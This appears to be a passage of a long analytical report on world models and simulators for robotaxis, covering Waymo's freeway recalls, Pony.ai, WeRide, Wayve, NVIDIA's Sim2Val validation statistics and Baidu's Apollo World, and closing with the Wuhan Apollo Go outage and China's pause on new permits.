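On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company from operating or testing its autonomous cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

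Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the correction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

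Waymo already knew about the problem, having suspended freeway rides in May and issued a recall in June. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents up to that point, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Neowin reports that Waymo's safety committee began reviewing such cases on 20 April, including one from 11 April. All of this happened after Waymo announced the World Model.

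Waymo says the closed-lane events behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. An injury-crash comparison would therefore exclude them, even though each car put road workers at risk. A short run of events without a collision is also weak evidence that the risk was low. If each entry into a work zone had a 10 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 25 per cent chance of no collisions in 13 entries.

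The November incidents show that Waymo's checks as a whole, including simulation, did not ensure that its corrections worked, but they do not show that the World Model was the cause. Waymo may have simulated too few closures, or its simulated closures may have been too easy to recognise. The Critic could have failed to flag a mistake, or engineers could have seen the fault and trusted a partial correction too much. Waymo does not appear to have said publicly which of these happened.

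A rare fault can matter in a large fleet. Suppose the software misreads one closure in 1,000, and Waymo's cars pass 2,000 closures a week. They would enter two closures a week on average. Engineers who simulated 100 closures would probably see no failures. By the rule of three, they would need to simulate about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The simulated closures would also have to include whatever confuses the software. If the cause is a gap in a row of cones and the simulator always draws complete rows, more tests will not reveal the fault.

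Waymo's other November recall concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo car obeyed an officer before something briefly hid the officer from view. A simulator can test this only if it keeps the officer in the scene while hidden and keeps the signal consistent when the officer reappears. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

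Floods offer the most direct comparison between Waymo's simulator and the road. In May, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars that drove into flooded areas. Waymo had issued a recall over the same problem two weeks earlier. The flooded cul-de-sac in its February announcement shows that the company could already simulate floods, but not whether it used them to test the software its cars were running in May. The furniture floating past a house in that scene also makes deep water easy to recognise. A more useful test would be two streets that look the same, one under 5 centimetres of water and the other under 50.

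## World models at Pony.ai and WeRide

When a robotaxi drives into a closed lane or a flooded street, its developers have to find the cause and train the software to avoid the mistake. Pony.ai, one of Baidu's two main Chinese robotaxi rivals, has explained how its world model, PonyWorld, helps with this. The other rival, WeRide, uses a simulator called GENESIS.

Pony.ai says it has been building PonyWorld since 2020. It presented the current version, 2.0, in April 2026. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Unveils PonyWorld World Model 2.0* reports that the company already uses it in its Level 4 fleet and its research. PonyWorld mainly trains the driving software, though Gasgoo also mentions evaluation in simulation.

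Pony.ai uses "world model" in an unusually broad sense. *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model* describes a complete training system, which includes a definition of good driving and a model of how traffic moves and reacts to the AI driver. The expression p(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) covers the traffic model but not the definition of good driving.

Pony.ai has published much more about simulated behaviour than about simulated sensor data. Its driving software works directly from sensor data, so PonyWorld presumably has to either generate camera images and lidar points or adapt recorded ones, but the company doesn't say which.

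### What the software learns from

Pony.ai first teaches its software basic driving skills and then improves it through reinforcement learning in simulation. Its founder and chief technology officer, Lou Tiancheng, says the second stage takes the software beyond the limits of human driving data and deals with rare dangers, according to 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. The aim is to make this average as high as possible:

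J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

Here π is the driving software, rₜ is the reward it receives at moment t (negative for a penalty), and E is the average over many simulated drives.

Lou writes in *Why world models must do more than simulate* that the reward should balance safety, efficiency, comfort and social coordination. Pony.ai wants to learn the reward from data because fixed rules are too brittle. For instance, a rule against ever making another driver brake could leave a car stuck at the entrance to a busy road.

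Pony.ai's examples of failure include collisions and running red lights, but it hasn't published its reward or the data behind it. It also argues that human guidance becomes unreliable once software drives much better than people. It is therefore unclear who decides what counts as good driving. Collisions can be identified without human judgment, but someone has to decide how long a car should wait at a junction before it becomes a nuisance.

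Suppose a robotaxi needs to turn left across oncoming traffic. In this invented example, the penalty is 1,000 for a collision, 20 for making the oncoming driver brake hard and 5 for waiting for a larger gap.

| If the robotaxi turns, the oncoming driver | In the simulator | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| eases off | 90% | 80% |
| brakes hard | 9.9% | 19% |
| hits the robotaxi | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Average penalty for turning** | **3.0** | **13.8** |

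Turning carries a smaller penalty than waiting in the simulator, so the software learns to turn even though it should wait on a real road. Pony.ai acknowledges that training in an inaccurate world model can produce worse driving than imitating people.

### Faster learning with a differentiable model

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. In July 2026, Pony.ai's head of AI research, Bo Xiao, presented an addition called the Differentiable World Model, which calculates how a small change in an action would change the result. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* reports that this makes training more efficient "by an order of magnitude".

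In the earlier braking example, the robotaxi travels at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. If the car brakes at b metres per second squared, it stops this many metres short of her path:

m = 20 − 50/b

The derivative, dm/db, is 50/b². At b = 4 it is about 3.1, so braking harder by 0.1 would add roughly 31 centimetres to the margin. One calculation gives both the direction and the size of the improvement. With trial and error, the software would have to compare separate runs, in which the traffic might also have behaved differently. It would also have to work out which of the 75 steering, throttle and brake values in a 25-cycle stop made the difference.

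Derivatives are less useful when a small change in an action has a sudden effect, such as an oncoming driver deciding not to give way. Pony.ai still uses conventional reinforcement learning for complex situations that are hard to model explicitly. With a differentiable model, the software also learns the simulator's mistakes faster, such as overestimating grip on wet roads.

### From a fault on the road to new training

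Baidu's end-to-end software may not give engineers a list of objects to inspect after a near miss. Pony.ai addresses this problem with an "Intention" layer. With each driving action, Pony.ai's software produces a structured statement of the action's purpose, for example that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian on the right seems about to cross. The software learns the action and the statement together, so it doesn't need a separate language model to explain the action afterwards.

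Lou distinguishes four kinds of failure. If the robotaxi turned left and an oncoming driver had to brake hard, they would look like this:

| Source of the fault | What happened | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The software misjudged the oncoming car's speed | Its perception |
| Intention | It judged the speed correctly but chose too small a gap | Its decision-making |
| Execution | It chose a large enough gap but turned too slowly | Its control of the car |
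| World model | It had learned in simulation that drivers ease off, and this one did not | The simulated traffic |

Pony.ai has to compare simulated drivers with many observations of real ones to find faults in its world model, because more tests in the same simulator cannot reveal them. Suppose 80 per cent of simulated drivers give way when a robotaxi merges. If three out of five real drivers did, the difference could easily be chance, since a result that low would occur about one time in four even if the simulator were right. If 60 out of 100 did, the simulator would almost certainly be wrong.

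PonyWorld 2.0 can then write tasks for collecting the data it lacks. In Pony.ai's example, the software drives unsteadily at several junctions when the late-afternoon sun is behind pedestrians and two-wheelers. The system writes a task for the test team, which records such scenes at those junctions. Pony.ai uses the recordings to correct the scenario generator, and PonyWorld generates new training scenes for the software.

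Engineers can also turn one recorded encounter into hundreds or thousands of scenarios by reconstructing it and changing the road users' positions, actions and paths. For extreme weather and unusual road users, Pony.ai's generative models use internet data too, much as Waymo's simulator relies on general video.

The diagnosis depends on whether the stated intention is the real reason for the action. Pony.ai says joint training keeps the two aligned, but has not published a test of this. It could run one in the simulator by removing the pedestrian. If the car slowed just as much without her, she was not the reason, and engineers who trusted the statement might correct the wrong part of the software.

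### Whose data is most useful

Pony.ai argues that recordings of human drivers lose their value once the software drives differently from people, because other road users react differently to it. Only a large driverless fleet can record those reactions, so companies without one cannot catch up by buying more chips.

The argument is sound for new manoeuvres. But recordings of human drivers still show how closely people follow other vehicles and how quickly they brake, and Pony.ai has not published a comparison of world models trained with and without driverless data. If the argument is right, it favours Baidu, because Apollo Go has driven more than 240 million kilometres with no safety driver, while Pony.ai cites "tens of millions of kilometers" of autonomous driving data.

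### WeRide's GENESIS

WeRide launched GENESIS (Generative Engineered Neural Environment for Simulated Intelligence in Self-driving) in late January 2026. The launch announcement, WeRide (2025), carries the wrong year. *WeRide GENESIS Unites Physical and Generative AI to Redefine Autonomous Driving Simulation*, the copy published by Zhang and Xing (2026), confirms the January 2026 date.

The simulator both trains and tests driving software, for robotaxis and for driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars. It has four modules:

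- AI Scenarios builds the roads, weather and events, from sudden cut-ins to earthquakes.
- AI Agents controls drivers, riders and pedestrians, whose behaviour ranges from routine to dangerous.
- AI Metrics scores safety, compliance with the rules, comfort and travel efficiency. Sudden braking, for example, lowers the comfort score.
- AI Diagnosis looks for the cause of poor driving and suggests a correction, which engineers then test again.

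GENESIS generates both traffic behaviour and sensor data. WeRide shows lidar points that the system created from real scenes, and says it supports different sensor positions and vehicles. WeRide trained the scenario module on billions of kilometres of "real-world and simulated driving data", but doesn't give the share of each. If most of this data was simulated, the module may have learned to reproduce an earlier simulator's mistakes.

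WeRide shows the effect of traffic that reacts with three runs of the same scene. The old driving software hesitates until all the oncoming traffic has passed. The new software, without AI Agents, follows a preset path and crashes. With AI Agents, the new software anticipates the other cars and gets through safely.

This is weaker evidence for the new software than it seems. Turning on AI Agents may also have changed how the other cars behaved. The crash might have happened only because the other cars could not react, as in replay, and the safe run might have succeeded because they gave way. WeRide doesn't show the old software running with AI Agents, which might have done just as well. To separate the two effects, WeRide would need to run both versions many times among the same reacting drivers, and compare those drivers with real ones.

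In July, WeRide (2026) also introduced WITT, a model that chooses what GENESIS should simulate. WITT breaks driving videos down into small checkable facts, such as "a pedestrian is entering the crossing". It can send rare scenes to GENESIS, which creates variations of them for training, and common scenes to reinforcement learning. Unclear recordings go to a separate review.

WITT can process up to 10,000 minutes of video a day on one graphics chip. If 4,100 vehicles each recorded a single video stream for ten hours a day, WeRide would need about 250 chips to keep up, which is feasible. Accuracy is harder to assess. WeRide reports that WITT makes about a third as many factual errors as leading general-purpose models, but doesn't give the error rate. A rare scene that WITT mistook for a common one might never reach GENESIS.

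### Fleets, savings and safety

Both companies published third-quarter results in November. The fleet figures below come from 小马智行's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and 文远知行's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), filed under the companies' Chinese names. WeRide's list of driverless cities and its cost figure come from a June announcement, WeRide (2026).

| | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---|---|
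| Robotaxis | 2,768 on 30 September; target of 3,500 by the end of 2026 | Over 2,300 on 31 October, among about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles |
| Driverless commercial service | Large Chinese cities, including Guangzhou and Shenzhen | Guangzhou, Beijing, Abu Dhabi and Dubai |
| Driverless operations in Europe | Trial with invited passengers in Zagreb since September | Buses at Zurich Airport with no safety operator on board |
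| Claimed benefit of the simulator | Training more efficient by an order of magnitude | Over 75% lower costs for collecting and labelling data |

WeRide says GENESIS can compress millions of kilometres of road testing into days. Apollo World, at its maximum of 100,000 kilometres a day, would take ten days to simulate one million. But WeRide gives no exact distance or number of days. It might also be simulating fewer, more difficult kilometres and counting them as a longer road test. Pony.ai's articles on PonyWorld give no simulated distance.

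WeRide's savings are not visible in its total spending. In the third quarter of 2026, its research and development costs were 465 million yuan, up 47.1 per cent from a year earlier and 1.45 times its revenue, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026). Higher spending on staff, outside research and cloud services contributed to the rise. The 75 per cent figure could still be correct. If data collection and labelling had made up a fifth of the research budget, the saving would have reduced the total by only 15 per cent, and new staff could easily have cost more than that. WeRide has not published what share of the budget they made up or the costs it used for comparison.

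Pony.ai cites its insurance premiums as evidence of safety. Insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 per cent as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 per cent in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate claims, so their prices are more independent evidence than a company's own description of its safety. But premiums also depend on policy terms, repair costs and discounts for large fleets, and they do not show how much PonyWorld contributed to safety.

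### The order of the announcements

| Date in 2026 | Announcement |
|---|---|
| Late January | WeRide launches GENESIS as a "general-purpose simulation model" |
| April | Pony.ai presents PonyWorld 2.0 |
| 25 June | WeRide describes GENESIS as a "world model" |
| 3 November | Baidu presents Apollo World |

Baidu presented Apollo World nine months after WeRide launched GENESIS and about seven months after Pony.ai presented PonyWorld 2.0. Waymo had also announced its World Model in February.

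The order is weak evidence of who started first. Baidu's researchers published BEVWorld in 2024, well before GENESIS came out. Pony.ai's date of 2020 is its own account of when it began building a training system, and that system may have had little in common with today's version. By a similarly loose standard, Baidu could trace Apollo World back to 2019, when its AADS system added reactive traffic to photographs of real streets.

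Competition may still have influenced when Baidu presented Apollo World. By November, Pony.ai and WeRide had spent months promoting their simulators as a reason they could expand quickly, and Baidu was entering many of the same markets. But Baidu was already using Apollo World to test Apollo Go's software when it presented the model, so it may instead have waited until the system was in use.

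## GAIA-3 and the evidence that simulated results hold on the road

Baidu, Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide have published much more about what their simulators can generate than about how well the results predict real driving. In December 2025, Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, launched GAIA-3, a world model specifically for evaluation. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), twice as many as its predecessor, and that Wayve trained it on ten times as much data.

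### Changing one path in a recorded drive

GAIA-3 lets engineers replay a real drive and change the car's path while the rest of the scene stays consistent, according to the survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026). Suppose a car passed 1.5 metres from a parked van, and engineers move the car's path half a metre closer. GAIA-3 redraws the van from the new position but leaves the cyclist ahead, the traffic light and the rain unchanged. If the driving software brakes where it previously did not, the new position is the likely reason.

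As in replay, the other drivers cannot react to the new path, so this kind of test is better suited to perception and small changes of path than to merging.

GAIA-3 can also generate dangerous events, vary a scene's appearance, and redraw the scene as another vehicle's cameras would see it. Redrawing is useful to a supplier like Wayve because its customers mount their cameras in different places.

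Altered drives are hard to check because nobody recorded what would have happened on the other path. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists many models, including Waymo's, that their developers say can predict such outcomes. For two of them, Vista and Drive-WM, the evidence consists of generated videos of unusual manoeuvres. Wayve checks the consistency of GAIA-3's scenes by aligning lidar points, according to an unsigned profile, *Wayve* (2026). This could detect a van that is half a metre out of place, but it couldn't detect whether a driver should have braked.

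James reports that, in early studies, GAIA-3's results closely matched real driving and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. He gives no correlation, number of drives or measure of driving for the first result. The rejection rate presumably describes how many generated tests are good enough to use. For example, if engineers used to reject 40 tests in 100 and now reject 8, they have 92 usable tests instead of 60, but software that passes all 92 could still fail on the road.

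Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to validate generative world models for safety evaluation.

### Driving the same scenes twice

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared simulated drives with real ones. Most of the team worked at the American chip company NVIDIA. Their method starts from the fact that a road test depends partly on luck. If the car happens to meet quiet streets, its results look better than they should. Repeating the same drives in a simulator, and comparing them with many other simulated drives, shows how easy they were. The corrected estimate is

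F̄ − β(Ḡ − Ḡ′)

- F̄ is the average result on the road.
- Ḡ is the average when the simulator repeats those drives.
- Ḡ′ is the average over additional simulated drives.
- β is how much a difference in the simulator usually amounts to on the road.

In an invented example, a robotaxi brakes hard 5.0 times per 1,000 km on the road. In simulation, it does so 6.0 times on the same drives and 6.6 times on a larger, representative set. With β at 0.8, the estimate is 5.0 − 0.8 × (6.0 − 6.6) = 5.48. This is higher than the road figure because the road drives were easier than usual. The simulated car brakes too often, but this doesn't distort the estimate because the method uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

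The gain depends on the correlation r between road and simulator, which is 1 if the two results rise and fall exactly together from drive to drive and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With n road drives and k additional simulated ones, the variance of the estimate (a measure of how much it would vary if engineers repeated the whole test) is

(1 − r² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)/n

Var(F)/n is the variance with road drives alone. The team tested the method with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and can draw new camera views when the car leaves its original path. NVIDIA identifies this simulator as AlpaSim in its guide to its Alpamayo driving tools. The same driving software controlled the car on the road and in the simulator.

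| Type of road | Measure | Road drives | Additional simulated drives | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | Distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Intersections | Distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Bends | Distance to nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Bends | Distance from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

The correlation was above 0.9 for both measures. With this many simulated drives, even a perfect simulator could not have reduced the variance by more than 85 per cent. But the variances printed in the last row imply a reduction of 92 per cent, so one of them is probably a misprint.

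At intersections, the road drives alone gave an average distance to the nearest vehicle of 10.6 (presumably metres), with a 95 per cent range of about 8.6 to 12.6. Adding the simulated drives changed the estimate to 9.6 and narrowed the range to 8.8 to 10.4. Luo and colleagues calculate that road testing alone would have needed 807 drives to reach the same precision.

This is direct evidence that a simulator can help measure real driving, but high correlations are easier to reach here than in a complete taxi ride because each simulated scene reconstructed the drive it was compared with. If the real car was in dense traffic, the simulated one was too, so both would come close to other vehicles.

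The experiment also used only one version of the software, so it doesn't establish that the simulator would rank a better version above a worse one. Suppose an old version keeps an average distance of 10 metres both on the road and in the simulator, while a new version keeps 9 metres on the road but 11 in the simulator. For each version, the road and simulated distances could correlate almost perfectly across drives, because busy streets reduce both. Engineers who looked only at the simulator results would wrongly choose the new version. The *Sim2Val* method would reveal the mistake, because it requires road drives with the new version.

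Simulated results don't always correlate highly with real ones. The team also tested a four-legged robot that had learned to walk in simulation, measuring how closely it followed commands for speed and direction. Across 200 paired runs, the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and adding the simulator reduced the variance by less than half a per cent. A small model trained to predict real errors from simulated ones raised the correlation to 0.62. But the researchers had to set aside 50 of the 200 real runs to train it, and the variance still fell by only about 6 per cent.

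### What simulation could add to 700,000 kilometres

Baidu drives more than 700,000 km on the road for each software version. If it repeated those drives in Apollo World and added a very large number of simulated ones, k/(k + n) would approach 1, and the variance would fall to (1 − r²) times its original value. Because variance is inversely proportional to distance, the 700,000 km combined with simulation would give the same variance as 700,000 / (1 − r²) km of road testing alone.

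| Correlation r | Variance that remains | Equivalent road distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07, as for the walking robot | 99.5% | 0.70 million km |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.93 million km |
| 0.8 | 36% | 1.94 million km |
| 0.9 | 19% | 3.68 million km |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 7.18 million km |

For a rare event such as hard braking, a correlation of 0.8 means roughly that the simulator reproduces eight out of ten real cases and adds two that did not happen. At 0.5, it reproduces five and adds five. A simulator at 0.5 would therefore cut Baidu's road testing by about 230,000 km, or a quarter.

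The simulation also takes time, including a week to repeat the road test. If the correlation is 0.8, one further week of new simulated drives would make the road test as informative as 1.03 million km of road driving, and nine further weeks would raise that to 1.65 million km.

These distances describe the precision of an average, such as hard braking per 1,000 km, and do not apply to Baidu's requirement of no dangerous situations. If a version completes 700,000 km without one, every road result is zero, so Baidu cannot calculate a correlation with the simulated results. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of 4.3 dangerous situations per million km. Baidu would have to use measures that vary from drive to drive and show that they predict crashes.

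Luo and colleagues also assume that both the real and the simulated drives are random samples of the conditions the car will face. Baidu selects difficult scenes, so it would have to weight them by how often they occur. The method is also limited by its focus on averages, because a version could brake hard less often overall and still be worse at junctions where children cross.

### Comparisons between simulators

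Real drives are expensive, so researchers often compare one simulator with another. NVIDIA did this with OmniDreams, a world model that generates camera images frame by frame for AlpaSim. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents the model as a way to go beyond reconstructed scenes, much as Waymo presents its own.

NVIDIA ran four driving models through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, first with reconstructed images and then with OmniDreams. Traffic, physics and starting positions stayed the same. According to NVIDIA's project summary, the four models ranked in the same order by overall incident rate with both sets of images.

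Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. But three of the four were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and even a quite inaccurate simulator could rank the one-camera version last. A harder test would compare several versions with the same cameras and similar skill, because engineers have to choose between versions like these. The comparison also covers only the images, not driving on the road.

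Other studies examine whether a test without reactions, which takes less computing, predicts the result of a closed-loop test. In NAVSIM, a public benchmark from 2024, the software plans once from recorded sensor data and a program follows the plan for a few seconds. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version, which adds a step with synthetic sensor data. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), this data depends on what the software did in the first step. If its first plan takes the car half a metre too far left, for example, it has to plan again from there. Unlike the original, this version can test whether the software recovers from its own mistakes.

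*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the original NAVSIM score with results in the CARLA simulator for seven driving methods. The simplest measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took, had no correlation with closed-loop results. NAVSIM's score, which includes collisions and progress along the route, correlated better, but some methods still ranked differently in CARLA. The paper attributes this to the conflict between safety and progress, since a very cautious car can avoid collisions and still fail to complete its route.

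With only seven methods, two unrelated scores would by chance have a correlation stronger than 0.75 in either direction about one time in 20. CARLA is also a game-like simulator, so the study cannot show which of the two tests is closer to real driving.

The length of a test seems to matter too. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that its score agreed better with 4-second closed-loop simulations than with 15-second ones. A longer drive gives the car more time to reach situations that the short test didn't cover, and Apollo World's taxi rides last many minutes.

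The evidence on reactive traffic is mixed. In the *NAVSIM* experiments, letting other vehicles react made little difference to the correlation, though those vehicles followed simple rules. Luo and colleagues compared tests with fixed and reactive traffic in nuPlan and found a correlation of only about 0.43 for how often a car at an intersection came within a second of a collision. This safety measure agreed much less closely than the road distances in their main experiment. At that correlation, 700,000 km of driving would be worth about 860,000 km.

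### How a learned simulator misleads

Generated sensor data can look right to a person and still change what the driving software detects. NVIDIA checked for this by running a vehicle detector on video that OmniDreams generated for 1,000 test clips. FVD is the measure of video realism used earlier, and lower scores are better.

| Version of OmniDreams | FVD | Vehicle detection score |
|---|---|---|
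| Original, generates whole clips | 26.8 | 0.378 |
| Frame by frame, before distillation | 31.7 | 0.221 |
| Frame by frame, after distillation | 24.8 | 0.400 |

From the first row to the second, realism, as measured by FVD, worsened by 18 per cent, but detection fell by 42 per cent. Engineers who looked only at FVD would have underestimated how much information the images had lost. Distillation then more than made up for the loss. Baidu reportedly used distillation to speed up Apollo World and could therefore publish the same comparison.

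The remedy is to run the same perception software on real and generated data from the same moment and correct the generator where the detections differ. *Cam2Sim* (2026) extends this check from detection to driving. It rebuilds a recorded drive in CARLA and gives a steering model either CARLA's own images or more realistic reconstructed ones, to see which bring the car's behaviour closer to the original drive. Engineers testing a robotaxi would have to do the same with lidar.

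Errors in traffic behaviour are harder to see in a single frame. Simulated drivers who yield too readily hide bad merging, as in the earlier left-turn example. Those who drive erratically or fail to react cause crashes that would not happen on the road. NVIDIA reports that a driving model built from OmniDreams had collisions in 4.2 per cent of 574 AlpaSim scenes, compared with 6.9 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. Most collisions for both models were from behind, at 3.0 and 5.3 per cent respectively.

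*Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on one entry in a public driving challenge that uses AlpaSim, reports that the other road users in the challenge follow their recorded paths. If NVIDIA's test worked the same way, a car that drove more slowly than the recorded one could be hit from behind by a driver who would have braked in real life. Without the collisions from behind, the rates are about 1.6 and 1.3 per cent, or roughly nine scenes against seven. The new model may be safer, but most of its measured advantage comes from having fewer collisions from behind, the kind that fixed traffic is most likely to produce artificially.

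Developers can compare simulated drivers with real ones, as Pony.ai has to do, and can also repeat each test with cautious, typical and aggressive simulated drivers. If a new version is safer only among cautious drivers, the tests do not show whether it is safer in the city.

Physics errors matter most in rare events because the model has seen few examples of them. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second has to stop on a wet road for a pedestrian 21 metres ahead. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared in reality, but at 5.5 in the simulator. In the simulator, it stops after 20.5 metres, half a metre short of the pedestrian. On the road, it would need 22.5 metres and would hit her at almost 4 metres per second (14 km/h). The 10 per cent error in grip makes the car pass a test it should fail, and the video would look convincing with either grip value.

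One remedy is to leave the physics to a conventional program. AlpaSim has separate components for physics, vehicle control and traffic, and OmniDreams generates only the camera images. Engineers can then measure braking on a wet test track and correct a single number. This works well for braking and skidding but is less useful for a mattress that slides off a car roof, because someone first has to describe how the mattress moves. A generative model can at least attempt the scene without that description.

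Finally, driving software can adapt to the simulator's faults. If simulated cyclists tend to vanish just before an impact, software that learns by trial and error may not learn to brake for them. Repeated testing can have a similar effect even without training. If engineers test 50 versions on the same 500 scenes, and every version has a true collision rate of 5 per cent, the best is likely to score about 3 per cent by luck alone.

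Testing on scenes the developers have never used can reveal this kind of luck. The *Lao Siji* team used one set of AlpaSim scenes to choose its training method and final version, and the challenge organisers ranked the entries on a separate, private set. But private scenes from the same simulator don't reveal its faults, because faults such as vanishing cyclists occur in them too.

If driving software does much better in one simulator than in others, it may have learned something about that simulator rather than about driving, so it helps to test in several. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that earlier fully open driving models used only one benchmark or needed separate tuning for each. KE:SAI tests a single model on six. All the simulators could still share a mistake, so some tests have to take place on the road.

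### Measurements Baidu would need to publish

Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. For Apollo World, Baidu could supply much of the evidence from its own road tests. Each test already provides the real half of every pair, and Apollo World could provide the other half if Baidu can rebuild the recorded situations in sufficient numbers. It would need to publish:

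- the number of paired drives, how it chose them, and the software version, city and weather for each group
- the correlation between road and simulator for each measure, such as hard braking or the distance to the nearest vehicle
- the average difference between the two, because simulated distances that are always 2 metres too large can still have a correlation of 1
- the share of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that the AI Driver detects in real and in generated sensor data from the same moments
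- how often, and how soon, real and simulated drivers brake after the same manoeuvre
- braking distances on dry, wet and snowy roads, in the simulator and on a test track
- the results of several software versions in Apollo World and on the road

The more pairs Baidu uses, the more precisely it can estimate the correlation. If it reported a correlation of 0.8 from only 20 pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92, and its 700,000 km could be equivalent to between 1.0 and 4.4 million km. With 138 pairs, as in the *Sim2Val* experiment at intersections, the range would be 1.5 to 2.6 million km.

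Comparing versions would be the most informative, because Baidu uses the simulator to decide which software to improve and which to reject. If Apollo World ranked five versions at random, it would have a one in 120 chance of matching their order on the road. Baidu would have to include versions that failed their road tests, because those that passed may be so similar that luck largely determines their order on the road. With only passing versions, a simulator that approved every version would also look as accurate as one that could recognise a dangerous version.

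## The 2026 Wuhan outage and the rules on simulated testing

A simulator can match real driving on all of these measures and still omit the kind of fault that probably stopped about 100 Apollo Go robotaxis in evening traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Baidu has not explained the outage, but outside experts suspect that the cars lost their connection to its servers.

### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan is Apollo Go's largest fully driverless service area in China. Police there received the first calls about cars blocking the road at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, they reported no injuries and said they suspected a system failure had caused the disruption.

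Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, while some later accounts give 80 to 100. Caixin reports that Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped in traffic. The others may have been parked, or the fault may not have affected them.

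The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some sat in their cars for nearly two hours. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that cars stood in the main lanes of the Third Ring expressway, some for over half an hour, and that other vehicles hit them from behind. The Apollo Go app still showed the trips as normal.

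One passenger's car moved jerkily from the start, turned a corner and stopped, according to an account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund.

That remark is the closest the company has come to an explanation. When City News Service contacted customer service for *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, the representative claimed to know nothing of a wider malfunction and asked for a vehicle number. Customer service confirmed the next day that Apollo Go had suspended all rides in Wuhan. By early September, Baidu had not published the cause or described its corrections.

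A commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the lost connection as fact without naming a source. In its account, the loss triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy, the procedure a self-driving car follows when it can no longer continue safely. The experts cited by Internet Info Agency also considered a communications failure likely. But other faults, such as a bad software update or an expired security certificate, would also fit the facts.

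Residents saw Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. By August, passengers could book rides in a few suburbs, though in Caidian district they often waited a long time without any car accepting the order.

### The pause in new permits

On 14 April, officials from the ministries of industry, public security and transport met to discuss road tests of self-driving cars. They ordered a nationwide campaign of self-inspection and correction, according to CGTN (2026). Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) links the order to the Wuhan outage. Neither report mentions a halt to permits.

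Bloomberg reported the halt on 29 April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to its story, which The Star carried as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), the halt applied to new licences for Level 4 vehicles. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

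Bloomberg counted this as at least the second pause connected with Baidu. Regulators had frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go threatened taxi drivers' jobs.

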